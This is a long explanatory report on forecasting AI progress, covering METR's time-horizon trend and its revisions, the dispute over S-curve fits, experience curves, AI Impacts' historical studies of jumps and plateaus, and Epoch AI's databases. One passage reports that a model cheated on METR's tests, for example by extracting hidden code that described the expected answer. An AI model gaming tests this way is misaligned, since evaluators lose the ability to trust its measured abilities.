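They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fitted everything again. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the answer depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be in the study.

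The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. If a sample contains unusually easy tasks, every model's measured horizon is longer, but the slope barely changes. The slope also matters more than the starting horizon for a long forecast. Kwa and colleagues took a model with a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that a one-month horizon (167 working hours) was 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

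For the full series, their central forecast for reaching the one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They cautioned that the range leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

As models improved, METR began to run out of tasks long enough to test them. By the count in the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which most of the progress of 2025 took place. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31.

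With the new tasks, METR's estimated horizons for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the faster trend mainly to the new mix of tasks and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

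In the same analysis, Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When the METR analyst changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with those results would be strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few of them flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

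Other reasonable choices also lowered the estimate. Fitting different curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few of those tasks. All these figures fall within the model's official interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

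In May, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reported that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and that METR trusted neither figure.

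Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR's staff scored tests of AI ability designed by the models and considered none of them useful.

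### What the data window does to a forecast

The January 2026 table gives three doubling times, each calculated from a different start date. The longest window uses old estimates for models released before 2023, because METR did not retest those models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in that table. The forecasts below start from that horizon.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
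|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours | 1,611 hours |

The highest forecast is about five times the lowest after one year and 23 times after two. The two-year forecasts range from less than two working weeks in the slowest case to more than nine working months in the fastest.

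The uncertainty in the starting point is also large. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which at the middle growth rate becomes 20 to 84 hours after a year. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the three forecasts. After two years, the top of the range is still about four times the bottom, but the ratio between the highest and lowest forecasts has been squared.

A long window averages over changes that may no longer matter, while a short one contains few models. The choice between them also depends on what caused the faster growth since 2024, which coincided with more reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues thought this was more likely than not to speed up the long-run trend, but that it could also be a single boost that ends once developers have made the easy gains. The LessWrong post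 *METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepted the faster rate but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable share of compute spending. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* doubted that anyone could detect such changes, because the measure is too noisy to show a trend over less than several years.

In the EA Forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one forecaster described choosing between the long-run trend and a faster one. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised their median to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real, and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

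The one-year forecasts came due in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle forecast and at the top of the EA Forum forecaster's range. The same article gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The comparison is rough because the article is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

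### How this differs from the academic procedure

Unlike the academics' random walk, the AI groups' regressions do not let shocks accumulate. If one laboratory finds a better training method and its next model lands far above the trend line, the regression still forecasts that later models will fall back to the line, even though the method remains available to everyone who learns of it.

A random walk estimates the average rate from only the first and last points. In the 2025 data, these are GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes, 2,253 days later, which gives a doubling time of 193 days. At that rate, the 6.5 doublings from o3's horizon to one month would take until September 2028. Kwa and colleagues' regression gave a later date, mid-2029, mainly because o3 was well above their trend line.

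The width of the random walk's range depends on K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and six years of data are too few to measure K well. If K is 0.5, the error formula gives an 80% range for the date that is a little over two years wide, much like METR's. If K is 0.83, the value Farmer and Lafond found for DNA sequencing, the range is nearly four years wide. When a series grows this fast, dates are less uncertain than levels. With the larger K, the typical error in the time horizon is a factor of almost seven, but the horizon grows by nearly a factor of four each year, so the error shifts the date by only about a year and a half.

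Kwa and colleagues checked that the trend of 2023 to 2025, fitted without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. This is not hindcasting in the academic sense, because it projects backwards, and it would not reveal a tendency to miss later accelerations. In its March 2026 analysis, METR did test its curves on held-back data, but it held back families of tasks rather than later models.

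Other AI researchers have tested their extrapolations against known results. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted the relation between smaller models' training compute and their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and then predicted the scores of larger models. When he extrapolated to ten times more compute, his average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score over many tasks and 18 points for single tasks. His method predicts scores for a given amount of compute rather than a given year, so a user who wants a date must also forecast compute. In 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models by hindcasting in the ordinary sense, using earlier results to predict later ones.

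Anyone can now check METR's original trend against a newer model. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, about 505 days after o3. Over that period, the 207-day doubling time would raise o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to about 10 hours. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models would raise it to 21 hours. If Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is right, the long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of four after less than a year and a half. For a random walk with a K of 0.5, that error would be about two standard deviations, which suggests bad luck, a larger K or a real change in the drift.

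One failed forecast cannot settle which. Academics can pool forecasts for many technologies to judge a method, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53, but AI groups cannot easily do this. METR has applied its method to other kinds of task and reports similar exponential trends, with horizons about as long for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. However, all of these trends come from the same few companies' models. One breakthrough would raise every series at once, so even fifty of them would contain far less information than data on fifty unrelated products.

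### The sigmoid dispute

Growth along a sigmoid, or S-curve, speeds up until the inflection point, halfway to the curve's ceiling, and then slows. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models in METR's data. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. They said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

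The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the sigmoid because it has one more adjustable parameter and was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, which is also how Ge and colleagues scored both curves. METR's regression minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon by half an hour counts as much as missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by half an hour, so the recent models determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

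The preprint's result implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. In METR's original data, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so if the curve was halfway up in early June, it was at about 100 minutes. Opus 4.5 had passed the ceiling before the preprint appeared, with 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the preprint's list of models stopped just short of that model. The interval for Opus 4.5 reached down to 110 minutes, so that estimate alone could not rule out the curve. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at five hours, which did rule it out.

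Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train for in 2024. The inflection point of the first sigmoid was in November 2024, and they projected that of the second for June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

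They support it with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic chart, the slope is roughly the number of sigmoids still in their early growth. With three, the slope is 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then 0. Growth can therefore look exponential for a while even if no single technology grows exponentially throughout. But the slope keeps falling unless new technologies start growing, and the slope of METR's trend has risen.

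Results since July 2026 count against the predicted flattening. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that exponential improvement was continuing, at least on tasks that a computer can check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a separate METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Ge and colleagues' model predicts a plateau only if breakthroughs stop, so they could answer that a new one has arrived. That would reconcile the model with these results, but the model could not forecast anything until someone can predict breakthroughs.

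METR rejects the S-curve without mentioning the preprint. It argues that the early part of an S-curve is indistinguishable from an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it also means the early data cannot rule out a ceiling. The title of a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a similar point.

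Growth on METR's tasks may also overstate growth in useful work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does inside companies, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the current level of ability but shows no plateau. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which implies a 50% time horizon of a couple of hours rather than a working week. That share was up from 23% in March, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

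### Why experience curves are rare for AI

An experience curve needs a count of units produced and a cost or performance figure for each unit. Solar panels have both, in watts and dollars per watt. For AI, the unit of production is unclear. A company may train a few large models a year and then use each one billions of times. A forecaster could count models, training compute, chips or the words models generate, and each count would give a different curve.

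Performance is harder to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no interval scale, meaning one on which each one-unit step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The shape of a trend depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose four successive models have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured in hours, progress is exponential, but scoring the models 1, 2, 3 and 4 ranks them identically and gives a straight line. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. Hours at least have a meaning outside the test, but Kwa and colleagues noted that an AI that could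 do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An experience curve of the usual form can't reach infinity after a finite amount of production.

The methods in AI forecasting most similar to the experience curve each avoid one of these problems. ARK Invest, an American fund manager, has applied Wright's law to AI computing hardware, where both units and costs can be counted. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls by about 3% each time training compute doubles. These scaling laws have the same mathematical form as Wright's law, but they use the compute that trains one model rather than a running total, and predicting words is not the ability that most forecasters care about. In a 2024 survey of methods for estimating how research generates new ideas, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used cumulative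 research effort in place of production. Their examples included software.

Someone who accepted cumulative training compute as production and the time horizon as performance could calculate the curve from their growth rates. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, its log growth rate is 1.61 a year, and cumulative compute grows at the same rate. A time horizon that doubles every 196.5 days has a log growth rate of 1.29 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the curve's exponent, 0.80, so each doubling of cumulative compute lengthens the time horizon by a factor of 2^0.80, or 1.74. With the 88.6-day doubling time, the exponent is 1.77 and the factor is 3.4.

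While compute keeps growing at the same rate, this curve gives the same forecasts as a time trend, by Sahal's equivalence. The forecasts differ only if spending slows. If cumulative compute came to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, the doubling time calculated from the first exponent would lengthen from 196.5 days to about 345, while a plain time trend would not change. But this calculation attributes all past progress to compute, including improvements from better training methods. Nordhaus found the same mistake in energy models, and here it probably exaggerates the slowdown.

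## What AI forecasters took from the history of other technologies

Because AI has a short record of measured progress, some AI forecasters have studied older technologies to see how long exponential trends last and how often progress jumps or stalls. Academic researchers had already collected much of the data these forecasters needed.

### The academic collections

In a 2006 paper in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Koh and Magee divided information technology into three functions: storing information, moving it, and transforming it by calculation. For each function they tracked a physical measure and a measure per dollar, which gave six series. The storage measures were the amount of information stored per unit of volume and per dollar. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

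All the measures are ratios of output to input, such as data stored per cubic centimetre of disk, so a disk that stores more only because it is bigger does not count as progress. In a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) reported roughly exponential progress in more than 40 long-term cases, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year.

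Magee used these cases to argue against the view that Moore's law came true because chipmakers planned around it. The other technologies also improved exponentially, though nobody had made a famous prediction about them. He also noted that an S-curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, whereas chips had about a billion by 2008. Ge and colleagues' S-curve for METR's time horizons failed in the same way, but much sooner.

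The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database is broader, and Nagy and his collaborators added the data from Koh and Magee's six series to it. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database is not a representative sample, because it draws on experience curves that others had published. Researchers probably publish such curves more often for products whose costs fell steadily, which would make progress look more regular in the database than it is.

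It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the database. Most of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used came from it, and Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) offers a copy of the records they used. The copy dates from December 2023, but its latest figures are for 2013. The Oxford researchers' newer collection covers 120 mature technologies, but it tracks how widely they spread rather than what they cost.

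### Exponential or faster

Koh and Magee assumed that each of their six trends was exponential and estimated one growth rate for each. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data. Like Koh and Magee, they used only the points that set a new record. They then fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

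Here y(t) is performance at time t, α and β set the curve's starting level and speed, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.69|λ| years. With a λ of −0.1, a doubling time of two years would fall to one year after about 14 years and to zero after about 29.

The estimated λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential for each one. Their test allowed a deviation from the curve to persist for some years and then fade, a compromise between the fitted line and the random walk.

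A doubling time of zero means infinite performance, which is physically impossible. If the curve is right, progress must eventually depart from it, but the estimated dates were far too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues distinguished this mathematical singularity from the "technological singularity" that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about.

Nagy and colleagues also tried two other curves in which growth speeds up. One joins two exponentials, so that growth switches once from a slower rate to a faster one. The other, which Kurzweil had proposed, is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra adjustable number. The joined exponentials scored best in five of the six series, but the differences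 were too small to show which curve was best.

The three curves nearly coincide where there is data and diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues expected the joined exponentials to forecast badly despite their good scores, because a trend that has broken once can break again. They also cautioned that fits to past data don't reliably predict the future, and they tested no forecasts in this paper.

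The same question applies to METR's data. The doubling time of AI time horizons is shorter when the calculation starts later, which could mean a gradual acceleration or a single switch to a faster rate. Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish between these with more than a century of data on computing, so METR's seven years of data are unlikely to be enough.

### A check on popular claims

In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber drew on both academic collections for *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. They were responding to popular books, including Kurzweil's, that described all information technology as improving exponentially. Muehlhauser kept meeting readers who took this literally.

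For computations per dollar, they extended Koh and Magee's series with newer figures from computer review websites and adjusted for inflation. The trend was still exponential, but they warned that it might not last, partly because of "dark silicon", the problem that a chip can overheat if all its transistors run at once. Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped improving exponentially in 2004. Performance per dollar kept rising because chipmakers put several processors on each chip.

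Memory improved less steadily. Using a computer science textbook and the Performance Curve Database, they found that the capacity per dollar of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had grown almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. According to a second textbook, the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for about twenty years (about 59% a year). From 1998 it doubled every two years (about 41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (about 19% a year). The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

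Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. A line fitted to the earlier prices would have predicted a quick return to the old trend, but that had not happened by 2014.

Rieber and Muehlhauser judged the trends from charts, without statistical tests, and called for a more thorough survey. Their findings do not contradict those of Nagy and colleagues, because progress in one kind of device, such as DRAM, can slow while information storage keeps improving through other devices. Koh and Magee tracked functions such as storage, rather than individual devices, for this reason. The distinction matters to forecasters because a trend in one AI training method might flatten while the trend in AI ability continues.

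Other AI forecasters knew of the Santa Fe data. GreaterWrong's *Technological Forecasting*, a topic page from the LessWrong forum, calls the Performance Curve Database "perhaps the most systematic attempt" at extrapolating past trends.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

If AI improved in one great leap, people would have little time to prepare. AI Impacts therefore began looking for past technologies that had improved in this way. Hsu (2015), in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that the group was offering $50 to $500 for good historical examples. It then had two large ones, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. By 2020, it had investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas, in work written mainly by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

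For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), researchers started with inventions that might have caused a jump in progress, which they found through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions. For each invention, they chose a related measure, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data. They then decided whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential and calculated how many years of that earlier progress the invention was worth.

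In AI Impacts' example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now brought it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it, which is a matter of judgment.

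Estimates of how many years of progress a new technology represents can depend heavily on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. Nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500, or eleven more doublings. That jump equals roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, but about three million years if it was linear, at 0.0015 units a year. AI Impacts' published figure of about 7,000 years is close to the exponential estimate.

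Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities in at least one trend, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines each one. The discontinuity sizes below are AI Impacts' estimates.

| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
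| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
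| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7, the first intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress hidden by an unrelated limit. Early aircraft improved year by year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The R-7 is similar, because an unpowered missile must travel very fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

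Other cases look more like surprises. Physicists thought the standard theory of superconductors ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later YBa2Cu3O7 did so at over 90 kelvin. The *Great Eastern* was about five times heavier than any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Its jump of 400 years assumes that warships had been growing linearly or exponentially. Their growth was accelerating, and projecting that acceleration forward reduces the jump to 11 or 13 years.

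### How common jumps are

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity, 15 had at least one large one, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. On average, these large, robust discontinuities happened about once per thousand years in each trend, which would make the chance in any one decade about 1%. But they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

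AI Impacts warns that these figures are at best a loose upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 technology trends contain a large jump. If most of the suggested trends come from those 50, a sample of 38 could easily include 12 with a jump, which would give a rate of 32% when the true rate is 5%.

The choice of measures also raises the count. The 1858 telegraph was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, the length AI Impacts chose, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Four of the ten events came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. However, AI Impacts studied some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps in other periods, so the bound is not strict.

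The random-walk model implies far fewer jumps for a typical product. In yearly data, a ten-year discontinuity is a step eleven times the average, so it requires a shock equal to ten years of progress. For solar panels, which have a yearly drift of −0.10 and a K (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks) of 0.15, that shock is 1.0, or almost seven standard deviations. If shocks are normally distributed, this would practically never happen. For a product with the same K whose cost falls by only 3% a year, the required shock is two standard deviations and should happen about once in 44 years. Measuring jumps in years of past progress therefore makes them look common in slow, noisy trends.

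Farmer and Lafond found that slow technologies are usually less noisy, which makes the solar case more typical of their data. They disagree with AI Impacts partly because the two groups chose their data differently. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies with weak or irregular improvement, the kind in which ten-year jumps are easiest to find, while AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps.

Farmer and Lafond also studied costs, whereas most of AI Impacts' trends measure size, speed or another single feature. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in the 16 trends it called product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 per trend in the others. It found none in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, including the price of books. Even nuclear weapons, the largest jump since 1900, did not clearly make explosives cheaper for the same effect.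 Three trends is a small sample, and Grace notes that they were hard to measure. Still, the pattern suggests that smooth cost records are weak evidence of whether a capability can jump, which is what the AI groups want to know.

Grace asked what a more random sample of trends would look like and how the sizes of individual steps are distributed. The academic data could have helped with both questions. Nobody chose the contents of the Performance Curve Database for their jumps, though it is not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond had also published the spread of yearly changes for 53 technologies in 2016. The notes to AI Impacts' main page and to Grace's post cite neither source, but they do cite a history of optical communication, disease statistics, encyclopaedias and similar sources for particular cases.

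They also leave out management research, which has studied technological discontinuities since the 1980s. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published "Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments", a study of the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They found long periods of small improvements interrupted by rare breakthroughs. Some breakthroughs built on the skills of existing firms, while others made those skills obsolete and tended to come from newcomers. They mainly studied which firms survive, but they too measured how far an innovation departed from earlier performance.

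Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis came closer to AI Impacts' question in "Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation" (2005). They traced 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers, and found that performance tended to stay flat for long stretches between sharp improvements. A single S-curve fit few of the technologies well. In *Technological Change within Nested Hierarchies*, Funk used a model in which products contain subsystems to examine where discontinuities in information technology come from and when they happen. Grace's related observation about aircraft was that one dimension of a product had to pass a threshold before improvement in another mattered. She left open whether that pattern is common.

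Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. In a random walk with constant drift, a jump raises the level but not the expected rate of progress afterwards. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, an AI forecaster who sees a model far above the trend should expect a higher growth rate as well as a higher starting point.

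The investigation included only two trends in AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 followed such a smooth trend that a point four years ahead of it stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results, but that trend was based on just two years of data.

### When progress stops

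AI Impacts later covered the opposite case in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger. It covers eleven data series, eight of them from the discontinuity investigation. The other three, on farm tractors, locomotives and steam power plants, came from *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981) by Devendra Sahal, who had earlier shown that Moore's and Wright's laws can be equivalent. AI Impacts thus drew directly on academic research for both data and theory.

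Heninger counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average. The lengths of both varied widely, with plateaus lasting from 5 to 53 years. The brightness of artificial light rose by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years because of lasers, then did not rise for 19 years. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors did not improve from 1940 to 1970, when the data end.

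Heninger's explanations for plateaus include physical limits, changes in prices and the diversion of research during the Second World War. He also uses Sahal's idea of a technological guidepost, a basic design that engineers refine for years. Progress stops when they reach the best version of that design and resumes when a new design replaces it. This would explain why a plateau can end, and why an S-curve fitted to one design can give a misleading ceiling for the technology as a whole.

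According to the note, the group did no statistical analysis and looked for visible changes in the data, which makes the counts hard to interpret. The total of 18 plateaus includes two periods in which particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. At least three other plateaus were still under way when the data ended, so their full lengths are unknown. Most of the series also plot record values, which stay flat until someone sets a new record.

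Chance alone can also produce a plateau. In a random walk with the solar figures, the price has about a 7% chance of being no lower after five years. For the product whose cost falls by 3% a year, the chance is about one in three. Some of the shorter plateaus could therefore be bad luck while the underlying trend stayed the same, but chance is a much less likely explanation for those that lasted decades.

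## Shared AI data and joint studies of what drives progress

University researchers now use the data Epoch AI collects, and some have worked with its staff to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from computing power, from better methods and from the people doing the research.

### Epoch AI's databases

Epoch AI's main database lists AI models going back to 1950. By late November 2026 it had 3,731 entries, according to its field guide. An entry can include the developer, the release date, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the type and number of chips, the training time, the training compute and the cost. Staff also note how they arrived at a figure.

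About 64% of entries give the number of parameters, 38% the training compute, 15% the training time and 6% the cost of training. Epoch AI classes 1,128 of the models as notable. According to its *AI Models*, a model can qualify with over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a development cost of more than $1 million, among other criteria. Like the Performance Curve Database, the list is therefore not a random sample.

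When a developer does not disclose training compute, Epoch AI's staff prefer to count the operations rather than estimate from the hardware. For most language models the formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the training data × passes through the data

For each token (a word or part of a word), the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations. An estimate from the hardware, based on 1.72 million chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%, gives 7.7 × 10^23, about 8% less.

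For the most secretive developers, neither method works, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a fallback that uses test scores. Staff take models whose compute they know, fit an S-curve relating compute to the score on each test, and find the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's scores. This assumes that the developer's training methods were about as efficient as everyone else's. If they were more efficient, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

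Epoch AI labels each entry's uncertainty. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Since June 2024 these have been 90% intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and training time. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 is just over two years. Random errors of this size largely cancel out in a long trend, but estimates for the newest models that were all too high or all too low would distort the trend's slope.

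Other Epoch AI databases cover over 500 large computer clusters, over 170 types of AI chip and results on more than 40 tests of AI models, as well as data centres, chip sales and AI companies. All the data are free to reuse.

Epoch AI's list has one entry per model, rather than one per year as in the Performance Curve Database, and the entries mostly describe what went into making each model. To build a performance curve in the academic sense, such as one showing how the price of a given ability falls over time, a researcher has to combine test results with prices from elsewhere.

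### The price of a given score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. The paper first appeared in November 2025. Its four authors belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group led by Neil Thompson that studies the effects of advances in computing.

The team took test scores and token counts from Epoch AI and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and lists what they cost to use. Artificial Analysis does not publish its old prices in an accessible form, so the team recovered them from Internet Archive copies of its web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They studied three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software).

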